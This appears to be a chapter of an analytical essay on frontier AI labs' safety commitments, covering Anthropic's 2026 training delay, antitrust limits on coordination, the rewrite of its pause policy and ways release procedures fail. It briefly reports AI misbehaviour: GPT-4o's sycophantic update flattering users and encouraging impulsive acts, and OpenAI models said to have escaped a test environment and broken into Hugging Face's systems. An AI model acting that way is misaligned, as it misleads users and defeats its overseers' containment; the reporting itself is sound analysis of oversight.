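On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced three measures that would slow its own progress. It had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). And for the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this wait an "experiment" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

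Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

In the two-company game, a company that holds alone gets nothing. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect a ruinous loss, perhaps because they thought the measures would do little to slow the company down. But one morning's share price is too weak as evidence to refute the game.

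Forecasters who modelled the measures reached a similar conclusion. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock |
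|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60-day wait (Lifland: 60 to 90 days) | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even double that would be less than a week. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, although researchers can keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. All these estimates are very uncertain, and both sets come from versions of the same group's model, so their agreement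 is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic said it delayed training mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks of security work before the weights exist could be valuable even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But the delay did very little to slow the race. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, which is true as a length of time, but the delay apparently set capabilities back much less.

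None of the three measures came from a rule that Anthropic had already written. The promises to delay in its appendix probably did not apply. Anthropic had just met the research threshold based on expected models, so it arguably would "imminently" have a highly capable one. But its competitors were only months behind, so it could hardly claim clear evidence that none of them would soon have one too. It also probably lacked strong evidence that all its competitors were safe, since OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

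This is to the leadership's credit, but it means other companies can't rely on Anthropic to delay again. Anthropic also didn't offer to delay for longer if OpenAI or Google DeepMind joined in. An unconditional delay gives them no particular reason to slow down, except perhaps to avoid embarrassment.

They would also have trouble checking it. Anyone can see whether Anthropic has released a model to the public, but a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that somebody would expose the company if the delay were a cover for racing ahead.

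Earlier that year, the companies had shown how hard it is for outsiders to tell when a developer is exercising restraint. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced a partial pause in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had disclosed that it had also paused. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, so the two pauses may well have overlapped. If so, both companies had paused for part of the summer, but only OpenAI had announced it at the time, and a company whose commitment depended on its rivals' restraint could have acted on the false belief that Anthropic had not paused.

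### Whether rivals may agree

Competition law is an obstacle to the obvious solution, which is for the companies to agree on a joint rule with dates and inspections. The law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to give customers less, and from a customer's point of view, two companies that agree to hold back their best models are doing that.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the rate at which they made models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers.

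Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that the public exchange amounted to an agreement among the chief rivals to progress more slowly than competition would require, and that this makes a subscription worth less. These are allegations, and endorsing an idea in public is not obviously an agreement to do anything in particular. As far as the reported complaint shows, none of the four executives named a date or a threshold that day.

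Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin.

The suit could discourage cooperation even if the plaintiffs lose, because it gives each company's lawyers a reason to keep any understanding vague. A vague understanding does little in the two-company game, where Birch holds only if it knows what Alder will do, what counts as a launch and how Alder would find out. Writing these terms down more exactly would make the agreement work better, but it would also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that the companies had one.

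Some kinds of cooperation probably carry less legal risk. A company can publish a conditional policy without a rival's agreement, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. Companies can also copy one another's safeguards without delaying a product, as in Anthropic's third scenario. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. He and Amodei both want the government involved, but Amodei also wants it to let the companies talk to one another in the meantime.

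## Revising a rule and breaking it: Anthropic's pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competition as its main reason. Its board had the power to change the policy and did so before any model had required a pause, so in the narrow sense the company did not breach the rule. Many people who had followed the policy closely still accused it of breaking a promise. Whether they are right depends partly on what Anthropic had promised, and the wording of the commitment changed several times.

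### From a duty to pause to a freedom to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. During a pause, it would work on the missing protections while its partners kept access to models that had already passed their tests. It expected most later changes to the policy to be incremental, such as a new safety level or slightly different tests. It could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

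The October 2024 rewrite gave Anthropic more room, though it sounded at least as firm. It called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate safeguards. If the required safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for one subject. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the company's security was adequate. The rewrite dropped the earlier prediction that changes to the policy would be incremental.

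The most important change was a footnote under which Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government. As GovAI points out, this was much broader than the 2023 exception, since an ordinary competitor could now trigger it.

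Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in May 2025, still contained the phrase "public commitment"; version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic still promised to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse, but it moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI finds it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the protections it still promises on its own.

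In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It accurately described this as a clarification, but nobody had doubted that a company may stop training its own models, and the 2023 text had mattered because it created a duty to stop.

| Text | What Anthropic undertook | How rivals' conduct could change it |
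|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To pause if safeguards fell behind | Substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | The same, unless interim measures gave equal assurance | Possible loosening if a rival passed a threshold, or soon would, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No general duty to pause | A duty to delay only if Anthropic clearly leads or all its close rivals are demonstrably careful |
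| April 2026 | The same, with an explicit freedom to pause | The same |

### The argument from competition

The introduction to version 3.0 gives Anthropic's main argument, which one can set out in five steps:

1. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do, and not on any one company's models.
2. If one developer pauses while others go on without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
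3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe.
5. So a developer should not bind itself to pause regardless of what the others do.

Anthropic had rejected something close to the first step in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. One can hold a company responsible for the dangers it creates even if its restraint would not reduce the total danger. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the rewrite, thinks this sort of argument against imposing a serious risk on the whole planet is reasonably strong.

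How much the second and third steps matter depends on how long the pause lasts and how close the next company is. A developer that stops for three months can keep studying its existing models and will still be near the frontier when it resumes. After two years, those models would be obsolete. One reader of Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite also objected that "careful" describes how a company behaves. A careful company that matches a careless one's speed to stay in the race may not remain careful for long.

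The fifth step follows from the fourth, but it doesn't fully justify version 3.0, because the 2024 footnote had already made the commitment conditional. Under that text, Anthropic would have had to stop at a threshold it couldn't safely cross, but only until a less careful rival was about to cross it too. With the leading American companies a few months apart, that might have meant a delay of a few months, followed by a public admission that AI had become dangerous. The argument from competition shows why a company needs such an exception, but removing the delay and the admission requires further justification.

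According to GovAI, Anthropic changed its default. It used to start from demanding safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. This shifts the default from favouring caution to favouring carrying on when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement of version 3.0. It wrote that it had expected to be able to show governments and other companies that the danger had arrived when its models reached a threshold. Instead, its models stayed in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could show neither that they were safe nor that they were dangerous. It supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk, but such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The US government had meanwhile turned towards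 competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the next levels, since RAND describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

Karnofsky also argues against rigid commitments in general. A rule written with good foresight makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but one based on bad predictions makes it harder to do the right thing. He worries that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and that burdensome rules with small benefits will turn people against safety work as a whole.

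He also argues that the rewrite is closer to the original idea than critics think, because a voluntary pause was never a core goal and there were escape clauses from the start. METR's founding proposal did suggest that a company might continue scaling if other developers' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and the company had exhausted every other way of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky's Carnegie primer proposed a simpler escape clause for when a developer that ignored the rules was close to building a more capable model.

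This is a good defence of Karnofsky's consistency, but it works less well for Anthropic. Anthropic published its first policy a week before METR's proposal appeared and included only the emergency exception. A reader in 2023 would have found a strict duty with no exception for ordinary competitors.

### What the old rule achieved

Karnofsky's best evidence for the old policy is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against weapons misuse. He says researchers prioritised them largely because the policy required that kind of protection. Anthropic agrees that the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards, and reports that it could meet the whole ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost.

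Karnofsky thinks the policy had a mixed effect on security. It made Anthropic expand its security work faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated that work on protecting the model weights, particularly by limiting how much data can leave the company's systems at once, since a thief would have to copy very large files. He considers this a reasonable bet but fears that it took effort away from many small, unglamorous repairs that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

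Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard did not cover such employees. Anthropic settled the matter in May 2025 by amending a footnote. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state, and the amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders. In its changelog, Anthropic explained that many people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic made it just as the standard was about to apply for the first time.

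Karnofsky foresaw trouble at the next level. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached the higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. This goal did not motivate people as the earlier one had. They could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

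It also put pressure on the testers. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, which would hurt the company badly and, in Karnofsky's view, do little good for anyone else. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. This is probably the strongest objection to the old rule, because a threshold is useless if nobody is willing to report that a model has crossed it. But a company could also address this by having someone else do the reporting.

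Karnofsky believes that most of the policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that a goal was public and had the leadership's support. After Anthropic published a report on its safeguards in 2025, he noticed that people who wanted to change a filter were often reminded that the company would have to explain the change in its next update. This suggests that publicity alone has some effect. However, Anthropic built the filters while they were also a condition for releasing its best models, so their success can't show what publicity alone would have achieved. Mowshowitz expects a company to invest less in its precautions once it no longer has to pause.

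### What people heard

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says in an account quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy was a binding commitment. Habryka had been asking about an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he thought the company had broken. Employees disputed that they had ever promised this, and said he should hold them to the scaling policy, which was an explicit commitment. Some told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect the weights from state-backed hackers, the requirement Karnofsky thought they couldn't meet.

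These were private conversations, but one similar exchange is public. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic couldn't have read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been defending the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed that they would stay the same. Read literally, his 2023 comment supports him. But the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop, and Habryka points out that the text left out the most important condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders would still have to think pausing was a good idea when the time came. Otherwise, they would change the policy. He doesn't think a policy counts as a commitment if the company can change it at will.

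Karnofsky replies that "at will" is a poor description of what happened. He began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. That is evidence that the policy was hard to change, and a year is much longer than the run-up to a launch. But it was hard because colleagues took the old text seriously, and no rule guaranteed that changing it would be difficult.

Karnofsky would like somewhat less anger next time. He thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but that people should judge each change on its merits without presuming that loosening a rule is wrong. Mowshowitz answers that this presumption was how people enforced the policy, since a company that expects anger when it drops a commitment has a reason to keep it. Outsiders could do as Karnofsky asks if they could reliably tell good reasons from bad ones. They often can't, so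 responding to every loosening with some anger may be the best they can do, even though this will sometimes protect a bad rule.

Critics also disagree with Anthropic about who relied on the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who worried about safety, and to promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. He thought it plausible that they had also used it to attract investors. Karnofsky accepts that such claims probably have some truth to them, but is surprised by how few people have said exactly who promised what and which decisions depended on it.

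Thomas gave the most useful answer from inside the company, in replies that Mowshowitz reproduces. He expects that employees sometimes used the policy to dismiss critics, and says it played some role in recruitment, though a smaller one than the talk of not pushing the frontier. He doubts that it made regulation worse and declined to comment on fundraising. He thinks the early versions contained "decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through", and that many employees, including him, showed poor judgement in 2023 and 2024 by presenting the commitments as much more ironclad than they were. Because he works for the company and supports the new policy, his admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic.

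Hubinger now thinks that people should put less faith in the original plan, because it depended on governments turning the companies' commitments into law, which he considers extremely unlikely. His colleague Sam Bowman likewise says that Anthropic misjudged what the political environment would be. Some critics are less forgiving, because they think the company helped to shape that environment. When Karnofsky cited the lack of strong political will for slowing AI down, one of them replied that Amodei had disparaged the idea of a pause in his essays, and could help to build that will by calling for one. GovAI, which is friendlier to the rewrite, agrees that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for it. Amodei publicly called for companies to slow down in September 2026, nearly seven months after the rewrite.

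### Four tests

A company may change a rule because it has learned something, or to escape a burden it had agreed to accept. Four tests help distinguish these cases: whether the company had openly provided for amendments, whether its reason for the change was new, whether the rule was about to constrain the company, and whether it listened to the people who relied on the rule.

On its text, Anthropic's policy passes the test of **open provision for amendment**, because every version named who could change the policy and how. But in the 2023 version Anthropic also predicted small adjustments, and removing the central duty was not a small adjustment. Karnofsky says he always expected the first version to change beyond recognition, but readers had only the document. Those who relied on the 2023 text therefore have the best claim to be surprised. By late 2024, Anthropic had removed the prediction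 and published the broad exception for rivals, though only in a footnote.

The evidence that Anthropic had a new reason to revise its commitment is mixed. The argument from competition was not new, since METR's 2023 proposal had already discussed what would happen if cautious developers slowed down and others rushed ahead. Karnofsky writes that the political outlook was not a recent discovery either. When he first promoted these policies, he doubted that a company could protect its model weights from states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He accepted the goal because he thought companies might push back on anything unachievable, and because he thought it was good to start by agreeing on what was desirable.

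Anthropic learned from experience how long a model could remain in the zone of ambiguity and how an approaching threshold affects the people who assess risk. Those lessons are good reasons to change a rule, and they are relevant to whether this one worked. But they mostly support changing how the company measures danger, and its decision not to pause unilaterally rests largely on the older argument.

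No model had triggered a pause by February 2026. Two weeks before rewriting its policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below even the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, though it was finding it harder to rule out that the model had reached that threshold. Karnofsky wanted to change the rule early because he thought that a change at the last possible moment would look much worse and that this moment might come fairly soon.

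A situation that would have tested the old pause commitment seems to have arisen within nine months of its revision. According to GovAI, the research threshold in version 3.0 uses the test that Anthropic had previously applied to the higher of its old research thresholds. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the new threshold. It had refined the definition in the meantime, so the threshold it met is not identical to the old one. But under the old policy, Anthropic would probably have had to slow down that autumn, invoke the exception for rivals, or argue that it had not crossed the threshold.

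Anthropic changed the rule when nobody was trying to release a finished model, which counts in its favour in one respect. Mowshowitz thinks the company broke its word but gives it credit for saying so in advance. However, Anthropic already knew that keeping the commitment would become difficult. Holton's account of resolutions fits badly with a long, deliberate change like this one, but it is useful for considering what pressure a rule was meant to withstand. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", so competition was at least part of that pressure.

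Among those who relied on the pause commitment, Anthropic's own staff had a chance to be heard before it changed. Thomas says many of them could follow early discussion of such a change from January 2025, and even more could see near-final drafts for at least three months before publication. Karnofsky also collected private comments on previews. The policy required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trustees' advice is not public. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only "very recently" before the announcement.

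The wider public had no such opportunity. In 2024 Anthropic had promised to update the public text before any change took effect, but it published version 3.0 on the day it took effect. A few days' notice alone would have changed little, but a month of public comment might have produced the specific accounts of reliance that Karnofsky says he has hardly seen, and Anthropic could have answered them before it decided.

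### Revision or breach

The best case for Anthropic is that it used its published power to revise the policy before it needed to, and explained the change at length. It also kept its existing protections. GovAI thinks the company had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the commitment and use the exception when the time came, or drop the commitment openly. The second option would have encouraged Anthropic to claim that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. GovAI's reviewers disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept the third option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. If a pause was in fact unlikely, the old text gave the public false reassurance.

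The best case against Anthropic is compatible with abandoning the old rule. Habryka calls the rule unworkable and thinks the company was right to drop it. He objects that Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from a firm assurance, then withdrew it once it saw how hard the assurance would be to keep, for a reason people had discussed before Anthropic gave it. If Scanlon is right about promises, only the people who received the assurance could release the company from it, so a board vote was not enough. It is no defence that the promise was a bad one, because someone who makes a bad promise usually owes something to those who believed it.

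These verdicts conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic could have revised its policy properly in 2026 and still have wronged people in 2023 and 2024 by letting them believe that it wouldn't. That is the most plausible reading of the public evidence. The policy allowed the change, but employees had described it as if it didn't, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression it gave.

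Internal records could strengthen or overturn this. The most important detail would be when Anthropic's leaders concluded that they would not pause alone. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it believed the safeguards it then required were achievable with enough investment and planning. Its leaders were misleading people if they already expected to abandon the harder ones, but they were learning if they changed their minds in 2025 after trying to plan for the next level. It would also help to know whether anyone in charge heard employees talk about being tied to the mast and failed to correct them, and whether recruits, investors or officials can show that they acted on what they heard.

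Anthropic's later conduct is also evidence. Karnofsky predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome finding no longer forced it to stop. Its November announcement that it had met the research threshold supports that prediction, but its public estimate in August, which made it look further from the threshold than its private figures did, counts against it. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to go ahead almost regardless of the risk, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period despite serious harm to its own interests. The six-week training delay announced in November is a start, but it is probably too short to meet his condition.

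## How release procedures fail

Anthropic ended its pause commitment with a board decision and a long public explanation. Release procedures usually fail more quietly. Staff skip part of a test, the company publishes a safety report weeks after releasing the model, or executives launch despite someone's doubts. Companies have described some of these failures themselves, and journalists and a lawsuit revealed others.

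### Missed steps

In October 2024, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had not fully followed its safety policy in the policy's first year. Three were the round of tests that was three days late, the replaced task list and the missing safety margin. The fourth, probably the most serious, was that some tests had left out basic methods of bringing out what a model can do, such as asking it to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

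Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 20% of its attempts. Testers who allow one attempt per task will place it well below the 50% success rate that Anthropic's 2023 policy used as a threshold for autonomous abilities. But a user who can make ten independent attempts, and can recognise a success, has an 89% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Anthropic thought it unlikely that its tests had substantially understated any model's abilities, and it began systematically tracking gaps in its testing methods. It responded to the other three shortfalls mainly by changing the policy, for example by doubling the interval between tests. Each change may have been sensible, but a company that relaxes a requirement after missing it will report fewer misses the following year even if its staff are no more careful.

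### Narrowing a requirement before it applies

A company can also avoid violating a requirement by removing it before it applies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the potential thieves it had to stop. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

Anthropic argued that people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the model than by stealing it. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 also covered insiders, with a structured insider-threat programme and a requirement that more than one person authorise access to the weights. The amendment didn't cancel those plans, but they no longer had to be strong enough to stop a technically sophisticated employee.

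Anthropic could instead have kept the original wording, applied the standard despite a known gap and reported the shortfall, as it had done the previous October. Outsiders would then have learned how far its security fell short of the requirement. Because Anthropic changed the wording first, they can't tell whether the original requirement was badly drafted or just too hard to meet by the launch. The narrower wording stayed in force until Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

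### Late documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would report publicly on the abilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models.

Google said the release was "experimental" and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and a longer technical report later that month. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was keeping them.

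The explanation depends on a label that Google chose. A model that anyone can use has been generally released in the ordinary sense, and it poses the same risks whatever the company calls it. Three weeks is also a long time when leading companies are only a few months apart. Google has since done better at least once, publishing the model card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day in November 2025.

### Overridden warnings

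In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to launch a sycophantic model update. The update generally did well in formal tests, and the small group of users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in the release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Executives weighed the good results against the testers' vague concerns and decided to launch, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

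The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used such ratings, among other measures, to judge trials. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test of that approval. The testers' impressions were valuable because they didn't depend on user ratings.

OpenAI completed the launch on a Friday. By Sunday it could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

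OpenAI's rules permitted the launch because they did not let testers' impressions block a release. OpenAI then changed the rules, committing to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are improvements, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide how much unease among testers is enough to block a release.

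### Bypassed approval

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. In 2023, Microsoft wrote that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release, and that they had used this process for several models, including GPT-4. But in 2022, Microsoft had given users of its Bing search engine in India access to an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed it.

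Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified about this in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself had posed a huge risk. She was worried about the precedent, because the company would need safety processes it knew people were "reliably" following as the technology grew more powerful.

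Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, which is a reason for some caution, but other evidence supports her account. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months before it became notorious, and Semafor noted at the time that Microsoft had not initially revealed the test. When The New York Times asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft first denied that it had involved GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior review, and said the board had approved them later.

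OpenAI's directors apparently did not hear about the test from the chief executive, Sam Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says Altman also told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. In an interview reproduced in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that Altman's inaccurate information made it basically impossible for the directors to know how well the company's safety processes were working.

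A review board can stop only the launches that somebody brings to it. Microsoft had the model and the customers, and evidently needed nothing from the joint board to give those customers the model. If the software had required a key held by the board, Microsoft could not have run the test without the board's approval, either by accident or on purpose. Neither company seems to have explained publicly how the test went ahead without the board's review or what they changed as a result.

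### Slower failures

A procedure can fail even if nobody skips a step. OpenAI launched the original GPT-4o in May 2024, and employees later told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests for severe risks into one week. An OpenAI representative replied, in the Sun Journal, that he had expected the problem and had agreed on a "fallback plan" with the company's leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities.

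The fallback was a good idea because it let executives keep the launch date without releasing a model that had failed, and it made it easier for testers to report bad news. But however well they prepare, testers still need time to investigate puzzling results, and a hurried team is less likely to find anything alarming. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some of OpenAI's testers had only days for work that had taken months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

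Staff who are short of time may also meet the letter of a requirement but miss its purpose. Anyone can check whether a deadline was met, but only specialists can tell whether a test was thorough. Anthropic's team did the opposite in 2024, when it finished a round of tests three days late and used the extra time to improve its methods. It could have finished on time with worse tests, and probably nobody outside the company would have known.

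Another slow failure begins when the people assessing a model are under pressure to avoid a positive finding because of the burdens it would bring, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic. Under such pressure, even honest testers can produce a biased result by examining unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. Suppose a model is above a threshold, and a noisy test wrongly places it below 30% of the time. If the team accepts a reassuring result but repeats the test after an alarming one and goes by the second result, the model passes 51% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3), even though each test was run fairly. The team could prevent this by deciding in advance how many times to run the test and how to combine the results.

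The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a still slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber seals in these joints were supposed to come back undamaged. When engineers found erosion on one after a flight in 1981, they concluded that the joint still had a good margin of safety, and the flights continued. Later flights caused worse damage, and the engineers gradually accepted more of it. Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**, in which a group comes to treat as normal something that was a fault by its own earlier standards.

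Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. NASA's formal reviews had approved each decision to accept the damage. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters warned that cold weather would make the seals less effective, and the company advised waiting. NASA managers challenged the evidence. Like OpenAI's testers, the engineers had a justified worry but not enough data to prove it, and their own managers withdrew the advice.

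AI companies could drift in a similar way when they rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, and it released both. If a company accepts slightly weaker evidence each time, it may eventually rely on evidence it would have rejected at the start. Anthropic at least treated this as a problem and began writing its sabotage reports in response.

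A lack of accidents makes such drift hard to notice. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last mission. Even if each flight had a 2% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would be more likely than not (0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.62). A dozen model releases without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that a company's release procedure is good enough.

Vaughan's idea is easy to overuse, though. Every complicated project tolerates some anomalies, most of them harmless, so after an accident investigators can nearly always find one that people had got used to. The idea is more useful before a launch, when a team can compare the evidence it is about to accept with the evidence it required two or three models earlier.

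### What two scoring studies found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study in which the median policy scored 18%, also shows that most policies contain little that would catch such failures. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored each criterion from 0% to 100%. They judged only the policy documents, and at least two colleagues reviewed each initial score. Scores for internal oversight were among the lowest.

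| Form of oversight | Highest score | Results elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Senior risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of twelve companies scored 0% |
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | The median was 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven of twelve scored 0% |
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Nine of twelve scored 10% or less |

Internal auditors are most likely to notice a skipped test or a missing approval, so their absence from seven policies is worrying, though some of those companies may have auditors they don't mention. A company that matched the highest score given on each criterion would still reach only 54% overall. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, and its criteria follow a framework by some of its own staff, so G42's high marks deserve some caution.

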